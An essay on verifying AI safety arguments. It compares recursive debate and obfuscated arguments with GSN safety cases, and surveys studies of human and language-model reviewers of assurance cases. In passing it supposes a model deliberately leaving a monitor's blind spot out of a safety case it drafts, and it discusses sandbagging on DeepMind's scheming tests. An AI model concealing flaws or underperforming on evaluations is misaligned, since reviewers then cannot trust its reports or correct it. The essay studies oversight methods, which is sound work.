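Brown-Cohen and Irving proposed a way for Bob to expose false claims of knowledge. Bob creates a similar problem with a solution he already knows, called a trapdoor, and gives it to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. For example, if Alice claims to know that a large number has no factor in any of 1,000 ranges, Bob can choose two large primes, multiply them and ask the copy about the product.

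If the copy gives a firm answer, Bob can continue the debate on his own problem, where he knows the factors and can disprove a false answer. If the copy answers "I don't know", Bob has to return to the original argument and pick a step there.

The method works only if Bob can create suitable problems together with their solutions and Alice cannot tell these problems from the ones that come up in real debates. If Bob chose his primes in an unusual way, the copy might notice and say "I don't know" only when he was testing it.

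Only some problems make it easy to plant a solution. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates this with cryptographic hash functions, for which nobody has a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Suppose a puzzle consists of some data and a target, and the solver must find a second piece of data that makes the combined hash equal the target. Bob can choose both pieces at random, compute their hash and present the result as the target. He then has a puzzle that looks like any other, but he already knows a solution. If the target is fixed in advance, as in Bitcoin's proof-of-work puzzles, he has to solve the puzzle to plant a solution.

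Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered letting Bob reverse the question. He could draw any route on a map and compare its length with some limit. If the route was shorter, it would solve the problem "Is there a route this short?" If not, it would solve "Is there a longer route?" However, finding a short route is easy, while finding a long one that never visits the same place twice is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. An honest Alice who could answer the original question might be unable to answer its reverse, so failing Bob's test wouldn't show that she had lied.

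A commenter on the post raised the more basic objection that the copy could answer "I don't know" every time. The person who replied conceded that this would count against Alice only if the planted problems were about as hard as the real ones, and that nobody knew how to express this similarity usefully. They also mentioned a different protocol with better properties, presumably prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in 2025.

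It is unclear how often a critic would need such a test. The replies suggest that milder cases are common. For instance, when asked for the best design, Alice might defend the best one she has found while knowing that a longer search would probably find a better one. Bob can win that debate if he has more computing time. Factoring is harder because a little extra work gets him no closer to the answer. It is still an open question whether gaps this wide occur only in problems with some special structure that a debate could exploit.

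### What the critic has to know

Better rules can't always remove the work of searching for a flaw. Li and colleagues consider a critic and a judge who can see the whole tree of claims but can learn whether a leaf claim is true only by asking for a judgement on it. They prove that the number of judgements needed grows at least as fast as ρ<sup>d</sup>, where d is the number of levels and ρ measures how easily errors in sub-claims can overturn the claim above them. In a conjunctive argument, ρ is the number of sub-claims under each claim. If each claim splits into four across five levels, a checker needs at least 820 judgements on the 1,024 leaf claims to be right nine times out of ten.

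The flaw is easier to find when a claim can survive some errors. Suppose a claim needs the support of most published papers, and Alice says that two-thirds support it. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it do not, so Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of finding an error if he checks one of the papers she counted, chosen at random. Here ρ is 4, even if there are thousands of papers.

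Li and colleagues' limit applies only when human judgement is a black box. A critic who understands why people judge as they do, or who can rule out a whole branch at once, might need fewer judgements.

Models are likely to have knowledge of this kind, but it may be hard to put into an argument. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that an AI's advantage over people probably comes more from facts it has learned about the world than from an ability to solve PSPACE problems. They cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This problem appears to be NP-hard in general, but AlphaFold probably does well because it has learned what natural proteins are like.

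Barnes and Christiano similarly distinguish between knowledge gained by step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to check, and knowledge gained by generalising from data.

A critic therefore needs little effort when every step is written out and can be checked alone, even if there are a million steps, but much more when the steps summarise knowledge that nobody has spelled out. In the caffeine review, Bob can check "this trial lasted eight weeks" by opening the study. The statement "trials like this usually overstate the effect" may draw on thousands of papers in the model's training data. If Bob suspects it is wrong, he has to find and examine the relevant papers, or ask the judge to trust his impression over Alice's.

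## From debate to goal-structured safety cases

Recursive debate and GSN both split a claim until each piece is small enough for a person to judge, so most parts of a debate have a counterpart in a safety case. The invented case for the coding agent shows how they line up:

| Debate | GSN safety case | The coding agent's case |
|---|---|---|
| The answer a debater defends | Top claim | G0: the agent is acceptably unlikely to do serious damage |
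| The split into smaller claims | Strategy and sub-claims | Follow an attempt from its start and argue that something stops it (G1 to G4) |
| The step the judge checks | Leaf claim and its solution | The monitor flagged 198 of 200 staged attempts |
| The opposing debater | Critic | Whoever finds the log of copied passwords |
| Picking a sub-claim to dispute | Attaching a defeater | The log, linked to G2 as a challenge |
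| The judge | Reviewer | Whoever decides whether the agent may run unattended |

A critic has more freedom than a debater, who has to pick one sub-claim at each fork and ends at a single leaf. In GSN, according to a formal description of the notation from the research institute fortiss, a defeater can challenge any element, including a strategy, a context or an assumption. SCSC's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for the notation, also allows for back-and-forth arguments of this kind. A critic who knows that G0 is false but can't tell which of the four sub-claims is wrong can challenge all four. This doesn't locate the flaw, but the critic no longer loses the dispute by guessing wrong at the first fork.

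A branch of a debate ends at a statement the judge can settle quickly, such as which version of a library a company runs, whereas a branch of a GSN argument ends at a solution, which refers to evidence held elsewhere. To learn whether the leaf claim above the solution is true, the reviewer may have to read a test report and question the engineers who wrote it.

### Most safety cases are conjunctive

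A hidden flaw is so harmful in a debate because one false sub-claim can make the whole argument fail. Most GSN decompositions have the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, discuss a claim that a program contains no unreachable code. Two sub-claims support it, one from testing and one from static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the claim follows only if both sub-claims are true, because each method removes doubts that the other leaves. Some writers instead treat the sub-claims as alternatives, since a reader who distrusts the tests can still rely on the analysis.

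Real cases sometimes contain an "or". Google DeepMind's case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme has two branches. The first argues that a misaligned model would need both exceptional stealth and an awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. The second argues that this model lacks at least one of the two. A mistake in the stealth tests therefore needn't defeat the case if the tests of situational awareness are sound. But the case also needs the first branch to hold, so the "or" sits inside a larger "and". If a model could do severe harm without either ability, showing that it lacks them would not rule out that harm.

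### Where the comparison breaks down

Barnes and Christiano were worried about arguments too large for anyone to write out, but a safety case is already written out, and a critic can read every line. The six outside reviewers of DeepMind's case describe their work in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, which came to four person-months across the group. Two of them each took one branch of the case, examined the logic of every element in it, and then criticised each other's findings.

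The reviewers read the whole safety case and were able to pinpoint a serious weakness in an important claim. DeepMind had argued that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a harmful model would need exceptional stealth. The reviewers cited two accidents as counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, people with access to a sensitive system caused severe harm without being stealthy, because the ordinary controls failed.

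A reviewer can see every claim in a written safety case, but the case can be too long to read. Even a reviewer who reads all of it may be unable to tell which claims are true.

Another difference is that the steps in a safety case are often inductive, meaning that the evidence makes a claim likely without guaranteeing it. In Barnes and Christiano's logical construction, a false conclusion guarantees a false leaf somewhere below, but evidence from tests offers no such guarantee. Suppose the company takes G2 to mean that the monitor misses no more than 2% of attempts, and the monitor actually misses 3%. It would still flag at least 198 of 200 staged attempts about 6% of the time. G2 would then be false even though the trial report was accurate and the engineers had made no mistake, so a critic searching beneath G2 for an error would find none.

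The size of this difference depends on the field. Lee and colleagues describe classical safety cases as typically deductive, with evidence such as design checks and formal proofs. They see AI cases moving towards induction and statistics, because developers discover what a model can do only after training it. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's own method, set out in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), authors should keep arguments mainly deductive and use inductive steps only if they must. One way to keep an argument deductive is to state the doubtful step as a claim, which doesn't remove the doubt but lets critics challenge it directly. G4 does this for the monitor's trial by stating that the staged attempts were at least as hard to spot as real ones.

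Debate and safety cases differ most in who bears the burden of proof. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* points out that in the usual form of debate, a debater who can't identify the flaw in an opponent's argument loses. A safety case puts the burden on its author. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) explains that in Assurance 2.0, if nobody can confirm or refute a defeater, the claim it challenges counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. Bloomfield and Rushby even allow for "nonspecific concerns that we are unable to localize more specifically". An honest critic who can say only that there is a mistake somewhere is therefore in a better position with a safety case than in a debate.

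### Three kinds of hidden flaw

The debate result is about flaws that nobody can find. An unsound safety case can also have a flaw that its author knows about, or one in how its claims fit together rather than in any single claim. The reviewer needs to respond differently to each kind of flaw.

Suppose a model drafts the coding agent's case and deliberately leaves out that the monitor can't read one type of file. This differs from an obfuscated argument because the concealed flaw has a known location. A critic with the same knowledge could point to it, and cross-examination or a check of the raw logs might expose it. Sometimes only the model under test knows about the flaw. DeepMind's reviewers objected that the company had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. If Gemini had done this, a leaf claim about its abilities would have been false without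 the human authors knowing. The reviewers recommend giving trusted outsiders controlled access to evidence that a company can't publish.

Questioning whoever wrote an obfuscated argument won't expose the flaw, because they don't know where it is either. Someone can write one without bad intentions. Barnes and Christiano begin their recipe for building one with "an answer you need to defend, that may or may not be true". A safety case author starts in much the same position, since somebody has usually chosen the top claim before the argument exists. A model asked to support G0 might write a separate claim about how each of the company's software components handles a malformed command. Every claim sounds right, but nobody has tested any of them. If one is false, neither the author nor a critic has a reason to single it out, so someone has to do further work on the claims to find it.

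In the remaining situation, every claim is true but together they don't establish the conclusion. Suppose the monitor flags 99% of attempts, and everyone agrees to call this reliable. If the agent makes 1,000 attempts a year, about ten get past the monitor, so G0 may be false even though G1 to G4 are all true. Barnes and Christiano's debaters used the same trick on physics questions, and the team responded by letting opponents dispute whether the claims supported the answer.

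GSN gives weaker protection against this. Adelard, a safety-case firm, explains in its guide to the notation that a strategy is optional, and that the author may link a claim directly to its sub-claims if the approach is straightforward. The step between them then has no wording for a critic to object to.

Assurance 2.0 deals with this by adding a side-claim to a step, stating what must hold for the sub-claims to establish the claim above them. For G0, one side-claim would be that the agent makes too few attempts for the missed ones to matter. Once the author writes that down, the bad inference becomes a false claim that someone can check. "A implies F" serves the same purpose in Barnes and Christiano's construction. Bloomfield and Rushby say that side-claims are often the main source of remaining doubt, and DeepMind's reviewers found that the company's case lacked some of them.

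The inference from test results to real use was also weak. The reviewers judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini lacked exceptional stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. A reviewer could not have assessed that gap by confirming the test scores.

### An illustrative case with 200 leaf claims

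In the earlier spot-check example, the judge recognised any false claim on sight. A real reviewer may miss one, so a clean review is even weaker evidence that every claim is true. As an invented example, suppose a conjunctive case has 200 leaf claims, and a reviewer thinks it equally likely that all are true or that exactly one is false. The reviewer checks 50 claims at random, has a 60% chance of spotting the false one if it is among them, and never objects to a true one.

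The reviewer has a 25% chance of picking the false claim and a 60% chance of recognising it, so the review finds the flaw with a probability of 15%. An unsound case passes the other 85% of the time, and a sound one always passes. After a clean review, the probability that the case is unsound is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 46%.

It was 50% before anyone started reading. The result changes with the number of claims checked and the number of false claims an unsound case must contain:

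| False claims in an unsound case | Leaf claims checked | Chance that an unsound case passes | Suspicion after a clean review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 85% | 46% |
| 1 | 200 | 40% | 29% |
| 20 | 50 | Under 4% | Under 4% |

Checking all 200 claims lowers the suspicion to 29%, which is still high for anything dangerous. Some suspicion remains because the reviewer may have read a false claim without recognising it. In the last row, the argument fails only if 20 of its claims are false. The same 50 checks then make it almost certain whether the argument holds, which is why redundancy is an attractive remedy.

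These figures all assume the flaw is in a leaf claim. If it is in an inference, checking leaf claims will never find it, and a clean review leaves the suspicion at 50%. A tree with 200 leaves in which each claim splits into about four has about 66 inferences, which the reviewer would also have to examine.

Fragile arguments are also a problem for honest authors. Suppose the 200 claims are independent and an author is 99% sure of each. The probability that all are true is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%, and the author should expect about two to be false. To be 95% sure of the whole set, the author would need to be about 99.97% sure of each claim, which is more than most evidence about an AI system can justify.

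A low figure here means only that the author lacks a good argument for the system's safety. The system may still be safe, but a reviewer looking only at the figures can't tell this author from one defending a false conclusion.

The 13% also depends heavily on the claims being independent. If they are all true or false together, for instance because they rest on the same test equipment, the probability that all are true could be as high as 99%. If the errors overlap as little as possible, it could be zero. The 200 separate estimates don't show which of these is closer to the truth.

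### Calculating confidence

Several researchers have proposed methods for combining estimates like these into one figure for the top claim. Barrett and colleagues tried two of them on part of a published template for a cyberattack safety case. The claim was that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three leaf claims supported it: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, the company would revise its safety case within five days, and it would withdraw the model within one more day.

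For illustration, they assigned the three leaf claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and gave probabilities for the side-claims too. Multiplying these together gave a confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, the sum of doubts, adds up the probability that each part is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%. The doubts came to more than 100%, so the confidence was zero. To be 95% sure of this one fragment, an assessor would need to be about 99.3% sure of each of its seven components, and the full case would require even more confidence.

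Barrett and colleagues also suggest having a panel of language models estimate the leaf probabilities, because others could repeat the exercise and inspect the reasoning. This might make the estimates more consistent. But it wouldn't help with an obfuscated argument if the panel had the same knowledge as the model that wrote the case, since the false claim would look as plausible to the panel as to that model.

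Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed both methods, no longer recommend either for general use. The results shrink at every level of the tree and depend little on how the argument works. In their new approach, the assessor chooses a formula according to why a claim has several sub-claims. If each covers a different hazard, the assessor takes a weighted average. If they give independent support to the same claim, as testing and static analysis do, the assessor multiplies the doubts. At 95% and 90% confidence, the doubts are 5% and 10%. Their product is 0.5%, so the combined confidence is 99.5%. If each step depends on the one before, as in the seven-day example, multiplying the confidences is still correct.

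The choice of formula makes a very large difference. The table applies four formulas to Bloomfield and Rushby's example of three sub-claims, and then to Barnes and Christiano's logical construction after ten rounds of splitting. Each of the 1,024 leaf claims in that construction looks about 99.9% likely to be true, but the construction's conclusion is false, so the correct confidence in it is zero.

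| Formula | Three sub-claims at 90%, 85% and 80% | Obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaf claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% | 0% |
| Product of confidences | 61% | 37% |
| Plain average | 85% | 99.9% |
| Product of doubts | 99.7% | Almost 100% |

The product of doubts doesn't apply in the last column, because these leaf claims don't independently support the same conclusion, and Bloomfield and Rushby wouldn't use it there. An assessor is more likely to make the mistake of using the average. An author encourages this by presenting the claims as covering separate hazards, and the false claim then has almost no effect on the result.

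Only the sum of doubts correctly rejects the false argument, by giving it zero. But it would also give zero to an honest argument of the same size if the assessor were equally unsure of every leaf.

Barnes and Christiano let the critic express what it knows more precisely by requiring debaters to estimate each claim's probability on the assumption that the earlier claims were true. An honest critic could say that A is 50% likely, and that if A is true, "A implies F" has no chance of being true. This gives the correct confidence in F at the first fork. But the second estimate comes entirely from the critic's belief that F is false, which is the point in dispute. A dishonest critic could offer the same numbers against a sound argument.

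Even for ordinary cases, there is little evidence that the calculations are reliable. In a review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve techniques and found that nine of them gave implausible results in some examples. In one example, they took a safety argument covering 21 hazards and replaced good evidence about one hazard with evidence that strongly suggested a problem. The calculated support for the top claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765 on a scale from 0 to 1.

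They then merged 19 of the other hazards into one, leaving the system and the evidence unchanged, and the support dropped to 0.079. An author could do the reverse and hide a bad result by splitting the good ones into more pieces. This means extra paperwork for a human author, but a language model can do it with almost no effort.

Another technique used a checklist to decide how far to trust a list of hazards. Graydon and Holloway imagined that one notoriously incompetent engineer wrote the list and another checked it, with their independence, training and dismal record all documented. The list could still earn a very high score, because the score depended only on whether such information existed.

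Few of the proposals had been tested on people. In one study, 31 master's students assessed arguments, but the same data were used to set up the technique and to evaluate it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway argue that whoever proposes a technique bears the burden of proof, and that people can trust numbers too much because they look precise.

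Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the example with many hazards does not undermine their method, because assessors must first check that the argument is logically sound, and a sub-claim with very low confidence would fail that check. This is a good answer if assessors can tell that the claim is weak. In an obfuscated argument, however, the false claim looks as strong as the others, so it passes the check and enters the calculation with 99.9% confidence.

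The numbers may still be useful for deciding where to gather more evidence or comparing two versions of a case. Barrett and colleagues concluded that working them out can improve a safety case even though the results are hard to trust. Two of DeepMind's reviewers tried a related way of weighing evidence and also valued the exercise, but they couldn't use its output directly. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and notes that in many situations the assessors will simply judge that no significant doubt remains. None of these methods can find a flaw that the people supplying the estimates don't already suspect.

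### Rejecting what nobody can check

A reviewer could avoid these calculations by refusing any case that is too hard to check. The definition that Feakins and colleagues quote supports this because it requires a safety case to be comprehensible. DeepMind's reviewers similarly write that if they had been working closely with the company, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information, including a full analysis of how the model might cause harm.

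Some debate researchers have made the same choice. In prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reject any argument in which small errors in the sub-claims can overturn the conclusion, even if the conclusion is true, because their protocol can't distinguish true conclusions from false ones in such arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes the effect as giving no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often.

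An obfuscated argument can spoil a debate by forcing a draw. It is much less of an advantage to someone writing a safety case, because they are refused permission to run the system if the case ends in a draw.

Reviewers will find it hard to know when to refuse a case, since an obfuscated one looks checkable because almost every claim they open turns out to be true. The rule therefore has to specify how much checking is enough. If the reviewer of the 200-claim case will accept it only once the suspicion falls from 50% to below 10%, the review must have at least an 89% chance of catching a single false claim. One pass through all 200 claims catches it 60% of the time, two passes 84% and three passes 94%, provided the reviewers don't tend to miss the same things. Three complete reviews would be a lot to ask of a company in a hurry. DeepMind's reviewers needed four person-months for one round,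 and they leave open whether a quicker cycle is possible.

Barnes and Christiano believe that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments small or robust enough to check in this way. If they are right, a strict reviewer will also turn away some honest authors whose systems are safe. An author can sometimes respond by claiming less. Barrett and colleagues point out that a developer may be able to support a modest claim, such as a limit on the probability of harm above a certain size, with more confidence than a sweeping one. The company with the coding agent could let the agent work only on test copies of the software and drop every claim about damage to the live system.

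Critics could also abuse a rule that any unresolved doubt blocks a case. They could defeat a long case without finding a mistake, just as a dishonest debater could. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to show that any doubt they leave unresolved poses a negligible risk, but it is hard to see how they could show this for an error that might be in any of 200 places.

Rejecting a safety case also protects people only if it stops the system from running, which it may not do if the model is already in use. DeepMind's reviewers couldn't determine whether the company had used its safety case in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or had written it purely as research.

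Even a reviewer with the power to reject a safety case would need to know how often reviewers recognise a false claim when they read it. The 60% in the example was an assumption, and at 30% the reviewer would need seven complete passes instead of three.

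## What human reviewers and AI critics find and miss in assurance cases

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, gives one rough measurement of that rate. In about 2006, two members of the team separately read three real safety cases and marked any faulty reasoning they found. One case supported a plan to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft over Europe. Another concerned a Swiss radioactive waste store that would have to stay safe for ten million years. The third was a preliminary argument for the safety of all European airspace. The readers judged only the reasoning, not whether the systems were safe.

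| Safety case | Pages read | Marked by reader A | Marked by reader B | Marked by both | Total after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance between aircraft | 9 | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Radioactive waste store | 22 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 2 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The total for the waste store is two because the readers later agreed that one of A's three objections was mistaken.

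The readers agreed even less about the aircraft case than these figures suggest. That argument repeats one weak inference 15 times. B marked every instance, while A marked four and then stopped bothering. Those four are the only fallacies both readers marked. If the repeated inference counts once, A found 12 problems, B found four, and they had one in common. Each reader also marked two ambiguous phrases, but not the same two. In the airspace case, both readers noticed that the argument goes from the safety of each region to the safety of the whole without covering what happens when one region's controllers hand an aircraft over to the next.

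Each reader's findings can be used to check how much the other missed. In the airspace case, A found four of the eight fallacies B found (50%), and B found four of A's ten (40%). In the aircraft case, counting the repeated inference once, A found one of B's four and B found one of A's twelve. The 60% in the earlier example therefore looks high, though two readers and three cases are too few to give a better estimate. A also had more training in logic than B, and the aim was to collect fallacies rather than to measure agreement.

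These flaws were also visible in the text to a careful reader. But if the coding agent's monitor couldn't read one type of file, a reader couldn't tell that from the wording of G2.

Greenwell and colleagues used their findings to compile a list of 33 fallacies for reviewers to check for. They assumed that people who write safety arguments don't set out to deceive, and left out fallacies that involve deliberate deception. One entry, the "verbose argument", covers weak claims buried in irrelevant material. An obfuscated argument is harder to spot because all its claims are relevant. The team planned controlled trials in which students and engineers would judge whether arguments were fallacious, with and without the list.

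### What a logic checker can catch

A computer could check the reasoning if someone first translated the case into formal logic. In *Formal Assurance Arguments*, Graydon surveyed twenty papers that proposed translating all or part of an assurance argument this way and found no substantial evidence in any of them that it helps.

Proof checkers can catch errors in an argument's form (formal fallacies), such as using the conclusion as a premise, but not errors that depend on what the words mean (informal fallacies). In Graydon's example, a program receives the premises that Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, and correctly deduces that Desert Bank is next to a river. A person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings. None of the seven kinds of fallacy that Greenwell and colleagues found was strictly formal, so a proof checker might not have caught any of them. Nobody knew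 how often human reviewers miss formal fallacies.

Translating claims into logic can also introduce errors. *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?* (Bloomfield, March 2025) describes a trial in which Gemini Pro turned 285 claims from real safety cases into simple logical statements, then back into English for comparison with the originals. The wording matched for 101 claims. The meaning survived in another 148 but changed or disappeared in 36, or about 13%. For instance, "socio-technical-financial-political complexities" became just "complexities", and one claim lost the clause "necessary to support safe operations".

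At that rate, in a case with 200 leaf claims, about 25 would change meaning, and a checker might approve an argument that differs from the one in the document. Translating back into English exposes many of these errors, but not all. If the model reads a heading about a threat assessment as a claim that the assessment is adequate, the English version will repeat the mistake in fluent prose. Bloomfield expected that clearer instructions and some filtering of the claims would easily improve the results.

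### Whether models think of the experts' objections

Other researchers have used language models as critics, asking them for defeaters. Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, tested GPT-3.5 on the assurance case for the system that protects CERN's particle accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider, from damage by its own beams. The case has 61 claims, for which human analysts had already written 103 defeaters. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about the machine, and asked for every defeater it could find. They did the same for six claims about a drone's battery, for which one of the team had written 20 defeaters.

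In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the human defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. That is a good result for a model that was already old in 2024. The model also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone team had overlooked, including that the drone might drain its battery dodging birds, which do attack drones.

The model did worst on defeaters that challenged an unstated assumption. One claim about the collider relies on detecting the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5's output was based on the assumption that it was.

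The match rate also doesn't measure how many bad objections came with the good ones, and a critic that raises enough objections will eventually cover most of an expert's list. Gohar and Lutz mention redundant and far-fetched suggestions, such as defeaters about budget constraints, but don't count them.

For *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (2025), Viger's team had GPT-4 write about 170 defeaters for parts of the collider case and a case for a car's adaptive cruise control. About 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the method on assurance cases and added about 32% of the model's defeaters to them. About 23% of the defeaters in that trial came only from the people and about 30% only from the model, so using both found more than either would have alone. But adding a defeater means only that a practitioner thought it worth answering,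 and it may have a good answer.

### Whether experts agree on a good objection

The reviewers in Viger's study scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on what the flaw was, where it lay and why it mattered. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed the scores from two of these reviewers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

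| What the raters scored | Kappa for cruise control (75 defeaters) | Kappa for the collider (97 defeaters) |
|---|---|---|
| What the flaw is | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where it lies | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it matters | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The negative kappa makes the two raters' agreement look worse than it was. They gave the same score to 42 of the 75 explanations (56%), but because both gave top marks to most of them, chance alone would have produced 57% agreement. They still disagreed on the other 33. Gohar and Lutz reported a much higher kappa of 0.81, but their raters only had to decide whether two defeaters made the same point, and seem to have discussed their answers before anyone calculated it.

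The raters agreed most on the score for locating the flaw, which measures whether the defeater names a specific part of the case, not whether that part is actually wrong. Viger's example of an unhelpful defeater is that "an unconsidered factor somewhere" might undermine one of the claims. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument can say little more than that, and would lose marks for vagueness despite being right.

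Rohlinger and colleagues also trained a program to score defeaters automatically, and argue that it is more objective than people. It averaged 0.84 out of 1 for accuracy on defeaters that the raters had disagreed about. That figure seems to count a match with either rater as a success, and a match is easy to get when the raters disagree and there are only three possible marks. Measured against one rater at a time, the program scored between 0.43 and 0.69. It gave the top mark in 169 of 184 judgements, so it would do little to help a reviewer choose which objections to investigate from a long list.

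### Estimating how many defeaters remain

Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro for defeaters to the claims in a report from the HARDENS engineering project. Their lists shared many risks, including incomplete requirements and faulty assumptions about hardware. Only Gemini's list included possible flaws in the logic of the assurance case itself, and only ChatGPT's included missing version control. Neither list included the defeater that Bloomfield considered most important, though both included the general class it belonged to. A reviewer of the coding agent's case would make a similar omission by warning that the test attempts might be unrealistic without noticing that the engineers who tuned the monitor had also written them.

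Bloomfield then tried to estimate how many defeaters both models had missed, using a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, tag them and release them, then make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has tags, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population. Here, each model's list of defeaters is a catch. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ defeaters and have m in common, the estimated total is

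N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose each model lists 30 defeaters and 18 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 30 × 30 / 18 = 50. Together the models have found 42 different defeaters, so about eight remain unfound. Bloomfield's overall list of 40 defeaters gave an estimated total of about 70, and a list of the 20 most important gave about 30. Bloomfield called the figures "not meaningful" and offered them only as a hint of what the method could do.

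The calculation assumes that a defeater on the first list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Models that learned from much of the same text will tend to notice the same defeaters, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. If the overlap in the example were 25 instead of 18, the estimated total would fall to 36. The models would have found 35 of those, so the search would look almost complete.

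The method doesn't count defeaters that neither model can find. Suppose a case has 100 defeaters, and each model independently finds 60% of the 50 easier ones and none of the 50 harder ones. The lists will again have about 30 defeaters each and 18 in common, so the estimate will still be 50, half the true number. The estimate leaves out the false step in an obfuscated argument because neither model can find it.

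Human reviewers' lists can go into the same formula. For the airspace case that Greenwell and colleagues studied, it gives 10 × 8 / 4 = 20 fallacies, six more than the two readers found together. The true number is probably higher, because both readers are more likely to mark the obvious fallacies. Combining a person's list with a model's might work better than using two models, since Viger's trial suggests that people and models miss different things.

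### Reviewing a whole case

A reviewer also has to decide whether the evidence and the claims fit together. Yu and colleagues tested this by giving four GSN cases to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced 960 reviews. The cases were small, with 24 to 76 elements each, and one was for a pump that lets hospital patients control their own pain relief.

The models scored each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed) on four criteria. Their average scores were similar, mostly around 3, but they agreed on individual cases about as often as they would by chance (multi-rater kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15).

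There was no agreed list of the real flaws, so one of the researchers rated how useful the reviews were. For criticising the argument itself, the best model averaged 2.7 on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). In a typical objection to a case for self-driving software, DeepSeek-R1 said that if the testing logs didn't cover both design and operation, they might not support the two claims that relied on them. One could say this of almost any evidence, and the reviewer still has to open the logs to find out whether it is true.

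Some of the cases contained known mistakes, such as two goals with the same label or a goal with nothing to support it. The models reliably found at least half of the duplicated labels, but not all, and sometimes overlooked unsupported goals. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrongly reported that a goal in the pump case lacked evidence, apparently because another goal had the same label. These experiments come no closer than this to testing critics on flaws whose location the researchers already knew, and a short conventional program could have found all of these mistakes.

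Checking the evidence itself is harder to automate. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues had an AI agent search a company's files and write 70 assurance cases for a wildfire monitoring system. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in these cases, 307 cited a document. The researchers point out that this count measures whether a reader can trace the evidence, not whether the evidence is correct.

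They also trained a program to judge whether a text supports a claim, and it was right 88% of the time on records from an independent auditor. But the test used at most 30 pairs of texts, and the negative training examples paired evidence with unrelated claims. A program can learn from such examples that a trial of the monitor doesn't support a claim about the hazard list, but it won't learn to recognise when the trial was too easy to support a claim about the monitor itself.

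Reviewers might examine a case more closely if they knew that a model had written it, though this wouldn't tell them whether the case is sound. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* reports that the best classifiers identified the author as human or AI in about 97% of 72 test cases. But 61 of those cases were AI-written, so always answering "AI" would have scored 85%. The researchers had also used GPT-4o to add the links between claims in the AI-written cases, so the classifiers may have been recognising those links.

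### What newer models change

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA study, reviewed 14 works on the subject. Seven proposed using language models to write arguments, six to find defeaters and four to translate arguments into logic, with some proposing more than one use. Eight tested whether their method was effective, but Graydon and Lehman concluded that none of the tests showed that it was.

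Some of those tests asked models about assurance notation, which shows little because the answers are in online manuals. Others checked whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written, but these were in papers published before the models' training data ended, so the models could have been repeating what they had seen. Most of these arguments and defeaters also came from small academic examples that lacked much of what real certification requires.

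Graydon and Lehman also argued that language models produce text without regard for whether it is true, and that they would struggle with unusual cases because they repeat patterns from their training data. This objection is much weaker now, because the AI agents that found more efficient attacks on 1,024-bit RSA keys in November 2026 weren't repeating a published answer. The newest critic in the experiments described here is GPT-4.1, released in 2025. Current models are far more capable and would probably make fewer of the simple mistakes that Yu and colleagues recorded.

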